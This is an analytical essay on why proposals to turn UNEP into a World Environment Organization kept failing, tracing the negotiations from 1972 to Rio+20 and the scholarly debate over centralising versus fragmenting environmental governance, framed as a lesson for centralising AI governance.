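# The Failed Proposals for a World Environment Organization and What They Imply for Centralising AI Governance

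## What is UNEP, and what would a World Environment Organization have changed?

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is the UN's principal body for the environment. Governments founded it in 1972, with headquarters in Nairobi, to coordinate environmental work across the UN. Since before UNEP existed, governments and scholars have proposed a stronger body, usually called a World Environment Organization, but every attempt to create one has failed. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on environmental governance, including Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp in a 2020 paper on centralising AI governance. How much the environmental case can teach about AI depends on what exactly failed.

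Centralisation means placing the governance of an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body. It comes in degrees, since the central body may only coordinate the institutions around it, or may absorb them or bind their member states. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often in rules. *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance* (Biermann, Davies and van der Grijp, 2009) describes the environmental field as fragmented, with hundreds of treaties and agencies and few formal links among them, resulting in gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies. *Institutional reform of international environmental policy* (Biermann and Simonis, 2000) gives an example of an inconsistency. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, credits countries for forests that absorb carbon, so a country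 could earn credit by replacing old, species-rich forest with fast-growing trees, contrary to the aims of biodiversity policy.

### A small programme with a wide mandate

Much of UNEP's later trouble stemmed from its legal form. The General Assembly sets up a UN programme by resolution. The programme has no treaty of its own and stays subordinate to the Assembly. A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), has its own founding treaty, members, budget and legal personality. The resolution of December 1972 made UNEP a programme with a Governing Council, a small secretariat, a coordination board and an Environment Fund for voluntary contributions. Only 58 states sat on the Council at a time. UNEP was to monitor the state of the environment, promote new treaties and bring environmental concerns into the work of other UN bodies, but it had no power to command those bodies.

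Ivanova, in *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution*, finds that UNEP's founders kept it small because they wanted something nimble, fast and flexible at the core of the UN system. UNEP would research policy and establish norms, and other organisations would carry out its recommendations. She rejects the common view that UNEP was deficient by design and argues that it has delivered on much, though not all, of its mandate. The French research institute IDDRI puts more weight on bargaining. Germany, for one, was reluctant to see any environmental structure inside the UN, and a programme with a small council and voluntary funding was the compromise. The two accounts are compatible, since a compromise can also suit the founders' purpose. But if Ivanova is right about that purpose, UNEP's small size is not enough to show that its design was deficient, because a body meant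 to prompt others to act does not need a large staff if they respond.

They mostly did not, and their number grew. Simon (2011), in *International Environmental Governance for the 21st Century*, counted 44 UN bodies with environmental mandates and almost 500 multilateral environmental agreements (treaties among three or more states on an environmental problem). About 70% of the treaties were regional, and some 150 were global. States had preferred to create new institutions rather than give existing ones more money and powers, and they left many of the new treaty secretariats outside UNEP, partly for political reasons.

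Environmental treaties created a heavy diplomatic workload. From 1992 to 2007, 18 of the larger treaties produced 540 meetings and 5,084 decisions, or roughly one meeting every eleven days. Ten major treaties alone took up about 115 days of negotiation in an average year, more than many developing countries could follow properly. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system, put administrative costs in this field at four times those in other areas of governance. These figures measure the burden of a fragmented system, but they don't show whether a unified one would have protected the environment better, which is disputed.

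Around 2010 UNEP had about 600 staff, while the WHO had about 9,000. Reformers often cite this comparison, which is a little unfair because the WHO does a good deal of in-country work that UNEP's mandate never included. The secretariat of the UN climate convention is a better comparison, as it employed around 400 people to serve a single treaty and its offshoots.

UNEP's other constraint was money. According to Simon, the regular UN budget, which all member states must pay into, supplied less than 4% of UNEP's funds. The Environment Fund provided 42% of the 2008–2009 budget of $406.4 million, and trust funds and earmarked contributions made up most of the rest. Earmarking lets donors monitor their money, but it makes the secretariat less independent and the budget less stable.

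UNEP's budget has grown a lot since then, but the Environment Fund, the part free of donors' conditions, has grown little. UNEP proposed a budget of $1.113 billion for 2026–2027, up from $872.3 million for the previous two years, mainly to match what it was already spending. The proposal includes $41.7 million (3.7%) from the regular UN budget, $448.4 million in earmarked funds, $378.1 million in global trust funds and $200 million for the Environment Fund. The Environment Fund's share is 18%, or 27% without the global trust funds, which may be the fairer comparison with 2008. The Fund has gone from about $171 million to $200 million in eighteen years, before adjusting for inflation.

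Participation in the Fund is broad, with more than 100 member states contributing in a single year, according to UNEP. The wider UN is in worse financial shape. Global Issues' *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular budget for 2026 that was 15.1% below the previous year's. UNEP gets so little of its money from the regular budget that the cut would have little direct effect on it. Governments have still worried about the effect, and statements reported by Third World Network include a call for developed countries to take the lead in funding, especially with unearmarked money.

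### The Environment Management Group

The Environment Management Group is the clearest test of UNEP's power to coordinate. Biermann and Simonis judged that the coordination board of 1972 and its successors had already failed to overcome the particular interests of departments, programmes and treaty secretariats. The General Assembly tried again in 1999 by setting up the group, with UNEP's executive director as chair. By 2010 its members included 44 UN bodies and treaty secretariats.

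Many of the group's members also sat on the Chief Executives Board, the UN's central coordinating committee. The UN Development Group, which had 32 members including UNEP, covered sustainable development, and other joint bodies covered water, energy and oceans. Nobody had clearly divided responsibilities among these bodies. Simon, relying on a 2008 review by the Joint Inspection Unit, concludes that the group achieved no notable success even where its responsibility was clear. The Chinese government said in 2007 that the group was unable to perform its assigned role, and many others agreed. A 2004 study had found about 60,000 environmental projects under way in the UN and no database that gave an overview of them.

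Muddled responsibilities are part of the explanation. Judging from UNEP's legal position, I think the rest is that its director could call the other agencies to a meeting but could not control their mandates or their money.

### What agency status would change

Before the 2012 UN conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro, UNEP's law division examined whether a specialised agency would have legal advantages over UNEP in a brief, *The Environmental Dimension of IFSD* ("institutional framework for sustainable development"). An agency would rest on its own treaty and have powers that UNEP, as a programme, lacks. It could choose its own head, write its own financial rules and ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions within its field. It could also adopt treaties negotiated under its auspices without going back to the General Assembly.

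How a UN body is founded matters more than what it is called. In the 1960s developing countries pushed for a specialised agency for industrial development. Instead, the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the UN Industrial Development Organization. Although it was called an "organisation", it remained subordinate to the Assembly and became a specialised agency only about two decades later.

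Creating an agency would have broadened membership less than it seems. The old Governing Council had a legitimacy problem because only 58 states could vote, while more than 100 environment ministers would attend the forum that met alongside it. An agency would open its main body to every state, but only states that ratified its treaty would belong, whereas all UN members automatically belong to a subsidiary body of the General Assembly with universal membership. The General Assembly could also grant universal membership by resolution, without creating an agency. It did so after the Rio conference, when the 193-member UN Environment Assembly replaced the Council and UNEP remained a programme.

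Reformers also hoped for steadier funding. Biermann and colleagues write that organisational status would imply a fixed budget. UNEP's lawyers were more cautious, and they seem to be right. Most specialised agencies do collect assessed contributions, which are dues set by an agreed scale, but no rule obliges them to. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, lets each member choose its own class of contribution. A new agency would also lose UNEP's share of the regular UN budget, which was $13.4 million for 2010–2011, because specialised agencies are financially independent of the UN. The lawyers sketched an agency with $500 million every two years, half of it from assessed dues. That would have been a very large improvement, but states would have had to write those dues into the founding treaty.

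Agency status would leave the existing treaties independent. Each treaty has its own Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of its member states that gets its legal authority from the treaty. An agency's ministers could send recommendations to these conferences, which would have to consider them but would keep the power to decide. States could develop new treaties within the agency, which might stop fragmentation from getting worse. The existing treaties differ in membership and procedure, and Simon thinks merging them is conceivable in individual cases at best.

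### Biermann's three models

How much a World Environment Organization would have centralised therefore depends on the proposal. In 2000, the political scientist Frank Biermann, a long-standing advocate of the idea, sorted the proposals into three models, which he and colleagues later described in more detail. All three go further than clustering, which would combine the secretariats, meetings or work of related treaties without merging the treaties or creating a new agency.

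The most modest model, "upgrading", would make UNEP a specialised agency like the WHO or the International Labour Organization, while other institutions would keep their independence. The new agency could run projects in developing countries, which UNEP's mandate to act as a catalyst does not allow. Its assembly might approve certain regulations by qualified majority. These would not bind treaty bodies, but states would not have to start a new negotiation each time. Biermann argues in *Reforming Global Environmental Governance* that sub-committees of the assembly could negotiate treaties for the whole membership to adopt, and that common reporting across treaties would reduce the burden on developing countries.

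European governments championed a version called the United Nations Environment Organization (UNEO). In 2005 the European Council asked for an agency based on UNEP, with a stronger mandate, stable funding and equal footing with other specialised agencies. This was only a mild form of centralisation, because it would have put a stronger body at the centre of a fragmented system while leaving the formal status of almost 500 treaties unchanged.

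"Streamlining" goes further by bringing the treaties into the new organisation and merging their secretariats. It is modelled on the World Trade Organization, which brought together diverse trade agreements. The treaties could share reporting, financing and dispute settlement. Some proposals would also absorb existing agencies, such as the World Meteorological Organization, which the lawyer Daniel Esty suggested. The organisation could make rules and carry them out, but it could not enforce them against states.

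The WHO's constitution provides a legal precedent for absorbing other bodies. It allows the WHO to take over the functions and resources of organisations in its field, by international agreement or by arrangements that both sides accept. A similar clause would have let an environmental organisation grow by consent, one institution at a time. Biermann and colleagues favour roughly this approach, with upgrading first and streamlining later.

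The most ambitious model, "hierarchization", adds power over states. The organisation would decide by majority and could punish a government that broke an environmental agreement, for instance with trade sanctions. Some governments supported similar ideas in 1989, when New Zealand suggested an environment protection council with binding decisions and 24 countries signed the Hague Declaration, which called for an authority on the atmosphere that could act without unanimity. The closest existing body is the UN Security Council. Biermann and Simonis note that an environmental counterpart would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify. Biermann and his colleagues see no realistic prospect of such a body for decades and doubt that it would be desirable.

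## Why was a World Environment Organization never created?

Every time governments have discussed even the mildest of Biermann's models, which would turn UNEP into a specialised agency, they have settled for a smaller reform. Bauer (2007), in *The Catalytic Conscience*, counts three peaks in the debate: around the Stockholm conference of 1972, in the mid-1990s, and after the Johannesburg summit of 2002. The last continued until the Rio conference of 2012.

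### Kennan's agency and the Stockholm conference

The American diplomat George Kennan made an early proposal in *To Prevent a World Wasteland* (1971), an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1970. Kennan accepted that dozens of international organisations already did useful environmental work. But many also promoted development or had close ties to the industries they would have to restrain, so he wanted a separate "watchdog". It would collect information, coordinate existing programmes, set standards, and help governments meet them. Its most important task would be to make and enforce rules for places that no state governs, such as the high seas and outer space.

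Kennan wanted roughly ten leading industrial nations, communist and non-communist, to found this agency together with the Scandinavian and perhaps the Benelux countries. He opposed founding it through the whole UN because that would bring in many small and poor countries, which he thought could contribute little and would slow every decision. National scientific academies would staff the agency so that experts, not diplomats, made the decisions. It might eventually cost as much as 1% of its members' military budgets. It would begin by giving advice and gain enforcement powers later, as states agreed to them by treaty.

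The idea had other American supporters. In the US Congress, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a resolution in 1970 to create a World Environmental Institute.

Governments debated an environmental organisation in the preparatory meetings for the Stockholm conference. Developing countries were suspicious of the whole agenda, which they thought rich countries dominated, and Simon describes their opposition as vehement at times. An organisation of industrial nations would probably not have reassured them. According to Bauer, governments in general were also reluctant to create another full organisation. They set up UNEP instead and made it the first major UN body with its headquarters in a developing country.

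### Two attempts in the 1990s

Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, revived the idea of an international environment organisation in 1992. The Earth Summit in Rio that year instead led governments to create a Commission on Sustainable Development to follow up the summit's decisions, and three separate conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification. Simon argues that keeping these conventions independent made coordination harder and UNEP less relevant. The United States was cutting its payments to UN institutions at the same time, and UNEP fell into a serious crisis.

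Four leaders made the next attempt at a special session of the General Assembly in 1997: Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong of Singapore. In a declaration quoted in Stakeholder Forum's *Final Reflections on Environment and Sustainable Development Governance* (2026), they asked governments to consider a "global environmental umbrella organisation of the UN with UNEP as a major pillar". Their coalition was broader than Kennan's club and included two large developing countries, but the declaration did not define the organisation's scope or powers.

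Governments adopted much smaller reforms in these years. Environment ministers renewed UNEP's mandate in the Nairobi Declaration of February 1997. In 1999 the General Assembly added the Environment Management Group and the Global Ministerial Environment Forum, a regular meeting of environment ministers. At the forum's first meeting, in Malmö in 2000, ministers called for a much stronger institutional structure but had not agreed on what it should be.

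### Cartagena, Dubai and Paris

UNEP's Governing Council then asked a group of ministers and their representatives to work out reforms. The group could not agree on reliable funding for UNEP, opening the Council to all states, moving treaty secretariats closer together or monitoring whether states kept their obligations. In February 2002, ministers meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, adopted the group's unfinished report together with a compromise brokered by the EU. The Cartagena package was meant to give the ministerial forum more political leadership within the UN. The Johannesburg summit endorsed the package later that year and passed the question of opening the Council to all states to the General Assembly, which had put it off six times by early 2011.

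American policy had hardened by then, and Simon calls the United States under George W. Bush an almost insurmountable obstacle to any far-reaching reform. In 2006 an American delegate told the UN that the existing treaties reflected "a good balance of coordination and decentralisation". He warned against a supranational authority that would control the treaties or add layers of bureaucracy.

France took up the cause in these years and, at a UNEP meeting in Dubai in February 2006, led a European push for a UNEO and for universal membership of the Governing Council. The United States, Brazil, India, Australia and Russia opposed both, and the talks ended without a result. Officially, this was because a UN panel on coherence would report that autumn and new consultations were about to start. Simon thinks the talks were also premature because governments had neither properly analysed the system's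 weaknesses nor agreed on what the system should do.

President Jacques Chirac tried again a year later with a conference in Paris. Kostakos, in a briefing on UN reform, counts 46 states that signed the conference's appeal to make UNEP a full member of the UN system. France also organised a "Group of Friends of the UNEO". *The promise of new institutionalism* (Vijge, 2013) is the fullest study of why the reform kept failing and draws on more than twenty interviews with officials and scholars. It finds that the group had only about 25 members, was never very cohesive and became inactive when Chirac left office in May 2007. China, Russia and the United States remained sceptical throughout.

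### Three rounds of consultation

The Mexican and Swiss ambassadors to the UN chaired the General Assembly's consultations, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and began with workshops on what was wrong with the existing system. In June 2007 the chairs produced a paper with two sets of options, one for strengthening the existing institutions step by step and one for transforming the system. They recommended the first, which they called "ambitious incrementalism", as the only approach that could win consensus. But when they drafted a resolution in 2008, they found that governments would accept nothing significantly different from the status quo, and they did not submit it. The consultations did produce the first general agreement on the functions that environmental governance should perform.

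Serbia proposed a new group of ministers in February 2009, and its first meeting, in Belgrade, gave the process its name. The mood was better now that Barack Obama had replaced Bush, and Brazil had been campaigning since 2007 for its own model, an umbrella organisation for both environment and sustainable development. Before the second meeting, the group's chairs, the environment ministers of Italy and Kenya, published a newspaper article in favour of a UN environment organisation. No delegation objected, but nobody had formally proposed such an organisation either. The group's final paper listed a specialised agency as one of five broad options, alongside a stronger UNEP, an umbrella organisation, reform of the UN's economic and social bodies, and streamlining of existing structures.

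A successor group met in Nairobi and Helsinki in 2010. It cut a list of 24 reform ideas to nine, and its conclusions were clear about functions but vague about institutions. It also split the debate, leaving the proposal for a specialised agency with environment officials and sending Brazil's proposal for an umbrella organisation to the committee preparing the Rio conference. Simon, writing in early 2011, still saw a rare opportunity for reform, though he expected no far-reaching decision before Rio.

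### Rio+20

The UN Conference on Sustainable Development (Rio+20) met in June 2012 with institutional reform as one of its two themes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012) records that the EU and the African Group called throughout the negotiations for turning UNEP into a UN Environment Organization. Together they made up about 80 of the UN's 193 members. According to Kostakos, UNEP also pushed hard for the change. The United States, Canada, Japan and others opposed it.

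The United States opposed the agency for familiar reasons. It doubted that an agency would do anything a programme could not, and it wanted to make the existing system cheaper before adding to it. The Obama administration was more open to reform than its predecessor but still generally distrusted international bureaucracies. Canada and Japan also opposed the agency, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

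The drafting process favoured the opponents. The draft had grown to more than 200 pages, and by early May delegates had agreed on only 21 of its 420 paragraphs. When the final preparatory meeting opened in Rio on 13 June, a working group accepted universal membership of the Governing Council. It could not agree on an executive body to oversee UNEP between sessions, and UNEP's legal status went to informal talks. Brazil, as host, took over the negotiations on 16 June and wrote a new consolidated draft. Delegates accepted the final text on 19 June, a day before the conference itself began, so the presidents and prime ministers who came to Rio had nothing left to negotiate about UNEP.

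The result was paragraph 88 of the conference's outcome document (United Nations, 2012), in which governments committed to strengthening UNEP as "the leading global environmental authority that sets the global environmental agenda". That phrase did not raise UNEP's status, since it comes almost unchanged from the Nairobi Declaration of 1997. Governments also reaffirmed the 1972 resolution that founded UNEP, and with it UNEP's status as a programme.

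Paragraph 88 then invites the General Assembly to strengthen UNEP in eight ways. The first two formed the core of the compromise:

- universal membership of the Governing Council, with other measures to make UNEP more accountable to member states;
- "secure, stable, adequate and increased financial resources" from the regular UN budget and from voluntary contributions.

The remaining points gave UNEP a larger part in the UN's coordination bodies and the lead in drafting UN-wide environmental strategies. They also gave it more work on science, public information and help for developing countries. UNEP was to concentrate its headquarters functions in Nairobi, strengthen its regional presence and involve outside groups more. Governments did not set an amount for the funding or a scale of dues. They also gave UNEP no authority over the treaties, and the document's next paragraph only encourages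 treaty members to consider further coordination.

The General Assembly accepted the invitation and replaced the Governing Council with the UN Environment Assembly. This was a real change because the new body had universal membership, which was half of what France had asked for at Dubai, where five large states blocked it. The change was also cheap and required no new treaty.

The financial promise has had less effect. UNEP's allocation from the regular budget has roughly tripled since 2010–2011, before adjusting for inflation, but it makes up about the same share of UNEP's funding as it did before Rio.

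### Has anyone revived the proposal?

Researchers and campaigners still discuss the idea. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (2021) includes a design for a new agency. In a short guide from February 2026, Stakeholder Forum, an organisation that works on public participation in the UN, suggested that a World Environment Organization could perhaps be pursued towards 2030. It added that the UN's current reform process, UN80, is a good occasion to revisit older plans. The guide names no government that has taken up the proposal since Rio. This is weak evidence that none has, because a short guide would probably mention a campaign on the scale of Chirac's but could easily miss quiet diplomacy. It remains unclear whether any government has revived the proposal in a smaller way.

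### Weighing the explanations

A group of willing states could legally have created a UNEO without the others. They would have needed a founding treaty, enough ratifications to bring it into force, and a General Assembly resolution transferring UNEP's staff and resources. But Simon thinks a UNEO was hardly conceivable without consensus, because an agency without broad support might have been weaker than the programme it replaced. The need for broad support gave every large state something close to a veto.

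The United States used it most consistently, and Simon gives American opposition particular importance. I doubt this opposition alone explains the failure. Four other large states sided with the United States at Dubai, so the proposal might well have failed there even without the American objection.

The United States argued that an agency would bring no real benefit over a programme, yet it stiffly resisted the change for years. Simon also finds an ironic lesson here: the status would apparently have mattered, because the resistance is otherwise hard to understand. This inference has some merit, but a government may also fight a proposal because it expects to pay for a useless bureaucracy. American resistance shows that Washington expected the change to have some consequence, but not necessarily better protection of the environment.

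China's objection was narrower. It supported a stronger UNEP that would help developing countries build up their own environmental policies, but made clear that it would never endorse an institution designed to monitor them. China had good reason to be wary of even the comparatively mild European plan, because several advocates saw a modest agency as a first step. Kennan expected his advisory body to grow into a "single commanding" authority, and Biermann and his colleagues wanted upgrading first and streamlining later.

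Many developing countries shared this worry and had others. According to Vijge, they feared that an environment organisation would draw attention away from economic development, that rich countries would treat their forests and other resources as common property, and that the new body might impose conditions and sanctions as the World Trade Organization does. One UN official told her that, in their view, the North had used up everything first and was now telling them what to do. But developing countries were never united on this question. African governments backed the agency at Rio. Brazil's president joined Kohl's initiative in 1997, but Brazil opposed a UNEO in 2006 and proposed its own umbrella organisation a year later. For Brazil, the dispute was largely about whether the new body should also deal with development.

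Vijge finds that treaty secretariats and other international organisations resisted because they feared losing staff, money and parts of their work programmes, and because they disliked being coordinated. Simon accepts that institutions guard their powers but points out that member states take the decisions. Simon's view seems stronger here, because the European proposal would have left the treaties formally independent. The secretariats' resistance better explains why nobody made much progress in merging the treaties than why no World Environment Organization was created.

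Simon's other explanation is that governments spent decades debating the form of an organisation without agreeing on what it should do. Rio+20 is a rough test of this, because by 2012 governments had agreed on the functions after three rounds of consultation, and the proposal for an agency still failed. The earlier disagreement may well have wasted years, but settling it did not win the proposal enough votes.

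I think the most underrated reason is the weakness of the advocates' own case. Simon writes that they never convinced the other parties that an agency would be better than a programme, mostly because their models were too vague. They also faced a dilemma, since an ambitious plan would frighten the hesitant states and a modest one would make the benefits harder to see. Several of Vijge's interviewees said more bluntly that an effective organisation was politically impossible and that a possible one would be too weak to be worth creating. Vijge adds that France promised neither money nor staff for the organisation it championed, and one interviewee suspected that the campaign was a free way to look green. That suspicion is a bit harsh on Europe as a whole, which supplied four fifths of the $89.4 million that UNEP's Environment Fund received in 2008.

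Vijge helps explain why the debate continued for so long without a decision. She counts about forty proposals and calls for an environment organisation, many of which repeated earlier ones. The debate was inconclusive partly because it took place mostly among environment ministers, who could not decide matters outside their own ministries. The General Assembly had the power to restructure the UN's environmental bodies, but wider disputes between rich and poor countries got in the way there. Governments also felt that they had to be seen to act, and creating a new forum or working group was the easiest way to do so. Each addition made the system more complicated and thorough reform more difficult.

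She explains this pattern with three theories of institutions and admits that they have limits. For example, the claim that complicated systems produce more complications is close to circular. But the pattern is clear in the record, and Rio fits it. Once governments had granted UNEP universal membership, advocates of an agency lost one of their best arguments.

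## Would one strong organisation have worked better?

Governments' refusal to create a World Environment Organization does not show that it would have been a bad idea. Scholars debated its merits mostly in the 2000s, and few of them defended an organisation with the power to punish states. Biermann and Simonis, who supported creating a new organisation, thought that sanctions would work only against developing countries, which would then stay out or fight for weaker standards. They preferred a body that would instead publish what each country had done about its commitments. Research on European air-pollution agreements suggested that comparing countries in this way could prompt the less willing governments to act. Scholars disagreed about whether even such a body would improve on the existing patchwork of institutions.

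### Coordination

Biermann and Simonis wanted their organisation to replace UNEP, the Commission on Sustainable Development and the Global Environment Facility (a fund that helps developing countries protect the global environment). It would also have absorbed the larger treaty secretariats. They compared this to the creation of national environment ministries in the 1970s and 1980s. Gemmill, Ivanova and Chee add in *Designing a New Architecture for Global Environmental Governance* that governments designed the existing system when environmental problems still looked local, distinct and open to technical fixes.

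The comparison with national ministries gives only limited support to the case for one strong organisation. *The Organization of the Impossible* (von Moltke, 2001) argues that no country really has an environment ministry. The US Environmental Protection Agency administers six major laws, while other departments handle federal land, the oceans, meteorology and environmental diplomacy. An agency with full responsibility for the environment would have extraordinary power over all the others, so governments avoid creating one. But the paper also recounts that rich countries began with agencies that only coordinated, found that these could not stop environmental crises, and replaced them with agencies that had budgets and executive authority. That part of the history favours something stronger than UNEP, though it doesn't favour a single body for everything.

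In *Stunting Green Progress*, a newspaper article from July 2000, Calestous Juma objected that the task was too broad. Methods for slowing global warming are of little use in protecting endangered species, and an agency for the whole environment would have to deal with almost every human activity. In *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance*, Juma (2000) also argues that a new organisation would become another layer of bureaucracy rather than replace existing efforts. This is unfair to Biermann and Simonis's proposal as written, which would have abolished three bodies, but the UN's record supports Juma, since governments had usually added new bodies without closing the old ones.

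It is also unclear how much harm poor coordination did. In *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, Oberthür and Gehring (2004) cite their own earlier research, which found that conflicts between environmental institutions were relatively rare and that the existing system handled them fairly well. They accept that the Kyoto Protocol's forest credits could harm biodiversity. But putting the institutions into one organisation would not remove that conflict if climate negotiators still met separately and thought only about climate.

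### Bargaining over many problems at once

Supporters also hoped that an organisation would make treaties easier to produce. Biermann and Simonis took the International Labour Organization as their model because it has used a fixed procedure to build up a kind of global labour code. Oberthür and Gehring reply that labour standards benefit from a shared organisation because many are too minor to justify a conference of their own. Most environmental problems are important enough to get one, and running a separate treaty costs little compared with implementing it.

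Their broader argument is the most systematic case against a World Environment Organization. They see no general difference in power between an organisation and a regime, meaning the rules and procedures that states build around a treaty. Reform matters only if it changes how states make decisions or which issues they negotiate together. They test three designs against this standard:

- An umbrella like the UN would leave both unchanged. It might save some money on secretariats and reporting, but would be largely symbolic.
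- An organisation like the World Trade Organization (WTO) would merge the treaties' meetings into "world environment rounds". This would change a lot, mostly for the worse.
- An organisation like the European Union would combine the issues but leave most decisions to specialised bodies, often by majority vote. It could work considerably better than the existing system, but they call it "grossly utopian" because states would not give up so much sovereignty.

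They conclude that no design could be realistic, significant and beneficial at the same time.

The WTO design relies on package deals, in which countries accept a loss on one issue in return for a larger gain on another. Suppose one country gains 3 from freer trade in cars and loses 1 from freer trade in textiles, while its partner gains 3 from textiles and loses 1 on cars. Each country would reject one of these deals on its own, but accepting both leaves each 2 better off. The objection is that environmental interests do not reliably offset each other in this way. Oberthür and Gehring point out that the United States was then the laggard on many global environmental issues at once. A country that expects to lose on both climate and chemicals has more reason to stay out if the two are combined.

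Threats are also weaker in environmental negotiations than in trade. WTO members can withhold market access from a country that breaks the rules, but nobody can shut a country out of the benefits of a repaired ozone layer. Threatening to stop protecting the ozone layer unless the United States cut its greenhouse gases would hurt the countries making the threat at least as much as the United States. Large packages also take a long time to negotiate. The Uruguay Round of trade talks took about eight years and the Law of the Sea negotiations took nine.

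Individual treaties had already adopted some of the stronger procedures that reformers wanted. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits by qualified majority, and a committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries allocates the treaty's funds. Both the ozone treaty and the convention on trade in endangered species allow trade sanctions.

This critique is persuasive about large package deals but too quick to dismiss organisational change. Oberthür and Gehring say that converting the old trade agreement, the GATT, into the WTO did not in itself add much capacity, because the WTO's strength lies in its procedure for settling disputes. But states created the organisation in the same negotiation in which they strengthened that procedure, so that a losing country could no longer block a ruling alone, as it could under the GATT. Founding an organisation can give states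 an occasion to change the rules that matter, although they may not take it.

### Trade institutions and poorer countries

Some supporters wanted a counterweight to the WTO, and Renato Ruggiero, then its head, called for one in 1999. Biermann and colleagues argue that a larger environmental body would deal with other major organisations on more equal terms. It might eventually take over environmental work from organisations with competing interests. The International Maritime Organization, for example, has an environment division but favours unhindered shipping.

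Juma thought governments should build environmental concerns directly into trade policy. Oberthür and Gehring doubt that a bigger environmental secretariat would help, because the WTO's influence comes from its members' power to grant and withdraw trade advantages, and the secretariat would have none to offer. Their argument seems right about formal power, but it leaves out the influence a well-staffed body can gain through expertise and persistence.

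The argument that one organisation would help poorer countries was mainly about money. Biermann and Simonis cite a UN estimate that the 1992 Rio action programme needed $125 billion a year in aid to developing countries, when the Global Environment Facility had a budget of about $2 billion. They suggested automatic sources of income, such as a charge on air travel, which a UN organisation could collect and distribute. But they admit that states could introduce such charges without a new organisation, or create the organisation without the charges. Juma notes that rich countries had not kept their earlier promises of money and technology, and Oberthür and Gehring see no reason why merging treaties would make them more generous.

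Juma also objected that an agency for the environment alone would break the bargain governments had made at Rio in 1992 to treat environmental protection as part of economic development. Biermann and Simonis tried to meet this concern with a "World Environment and Development Organization" in which rich and poor countries would have equal power. Their model was the ozone regime, where a decision needs two thirds of all members, including majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries. Equal voting power would have let poorer countries block rules they didn't want, but not force richer ones to pay.

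Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, had argued that "organizational tinkering" would not improve environmental governance. Biermann and colleagues count him among the opponents who later came to support a stronger environmental pillar, but the book they cite, *Global Environmental Governance* (Najam, Papa and Taiyab 2006), supports this only in part. Najam, Papa and Taiyab want stronger leadership and more coherence, but through practical reforms of existing institutions. They argue that the system has outgrown its design, not that it has failed. Their evidence also shows that treaties achieve little by themselves. Despite dozens of fisheries agreements, the oceans had lost an estimated 90% of their large predators by weight. They see what governments do at home as the ultimate key, and Juma had made much the same point.

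### When fragmentation helps and when it harms

A regime complex is a network of overlapping international regimes on one issue with no single authority above them, and theorists ask when such a patchwork works well. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources, such as crop varieties, which came under agreements on farming, trade, intellectual property and biodiversity. Overlaps arise because related agreements usually exist before negotiators start. A government that dislikes the rules in one forum may also seek better ones in another, sometimes deliberately creating a contradiction to force a change.

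Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011. They argued that governments' interests differed too much, and the future was too uncertain, for one comprehensive regime. Looser arrangements could let groups of states make progress on separate problems and adapt as they learned, but a badly designed complex could produce confusion and deadlock. In 2013, Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young offered a stricter definition, which requires at least three regimes with overlapping members and interactions that people recognise as potentially problematic.

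Flexibility burdens weaker states more than stronger ones, because moving between forums takes lawyers, diplomats and travel budgets that small delegations may not have.

Biermann and other colleagues proposed a way to tell useful fragmentation from harmful fragmentation in 2009. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, in *Governance Fragmentation*, later reviewed how researchers had used it. The scheme has three types:

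| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | One core institution, with others closely tied to it | Core institutions, with others loosely tied to them | Different and largely unrelated institutions |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
| Governments and other actors | All the relevant ones support the same institutions | Some stay outside the main institutions but cooperate | Major ones support different institutions |

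The review cites the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources as a rare synergistic case because it shares a secretariat and funding channels with its parent convention on biodiversity. Researchers have often classed climate governance as cooperative and energy security as conflictive. One field can also contain several types. In forest policy, institutions agree on vague aims such as sustainability but clash over concrete matters such as the role of civil society.

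This scheme suggests that a central authority such as a World Environment Organization would be most useful where fragmentation is conflictive, because that kind does the most harm. But in those cases major states back rival institutions, and they are unlikely to agree on one authority above them.

### Clustering and the chemicals conventions

Clustering was the main practical alternative. *On Clustering International Environmental Agreements* (von Moltke, 2001) starts from the premise that there were too many treaties but that merging them was nearly hopeless. States had merged treaties only once, with the Oslo and Paris conventions on marine pollution, and that took years even though both had the same few, wealthy members. Other treaties have different members, fall under different national ministries and have their own loyal supporters. Countries that host treaty secretariats also want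 to keep them.

Von Moltke therefore proposed clustering related treaties by holding their conferences together, sharing staff and reviewing each country's record across several agreements at once. Donors could encourage this through their control of budgets. Biermann and colleagues reply that clusters might create new divisions, since one could group treaties by pollutant, by function or by the part of nature they protect. They add that clusters would still need a strong coordinator, so they regard clustering as a step towards a larger reform.

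The best test is the joint management of three treaties on chemicals and waste. The Basel Convention controls shipments of hazardous waste across borders, the Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of certain dangerous chemicals to get the importing country's consent, and the Stockholm Convention restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. Von Moltke had already identified the agreements on hazardous substances as a fairly coherent group because UNEP managed them. But he expected trouble because many countries leave waste to regional authorities and control toxic chemicals nationally.

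In February 2010 the members of all three conventions met simultaneously in Bali and agreed to share services and a single head. They have since held their regular conferences back to back. The treaties stayed separate, each with its own obligations, membership and decision-making conference. A state can still join one without joining the others, and the United States has not ratified any of them.

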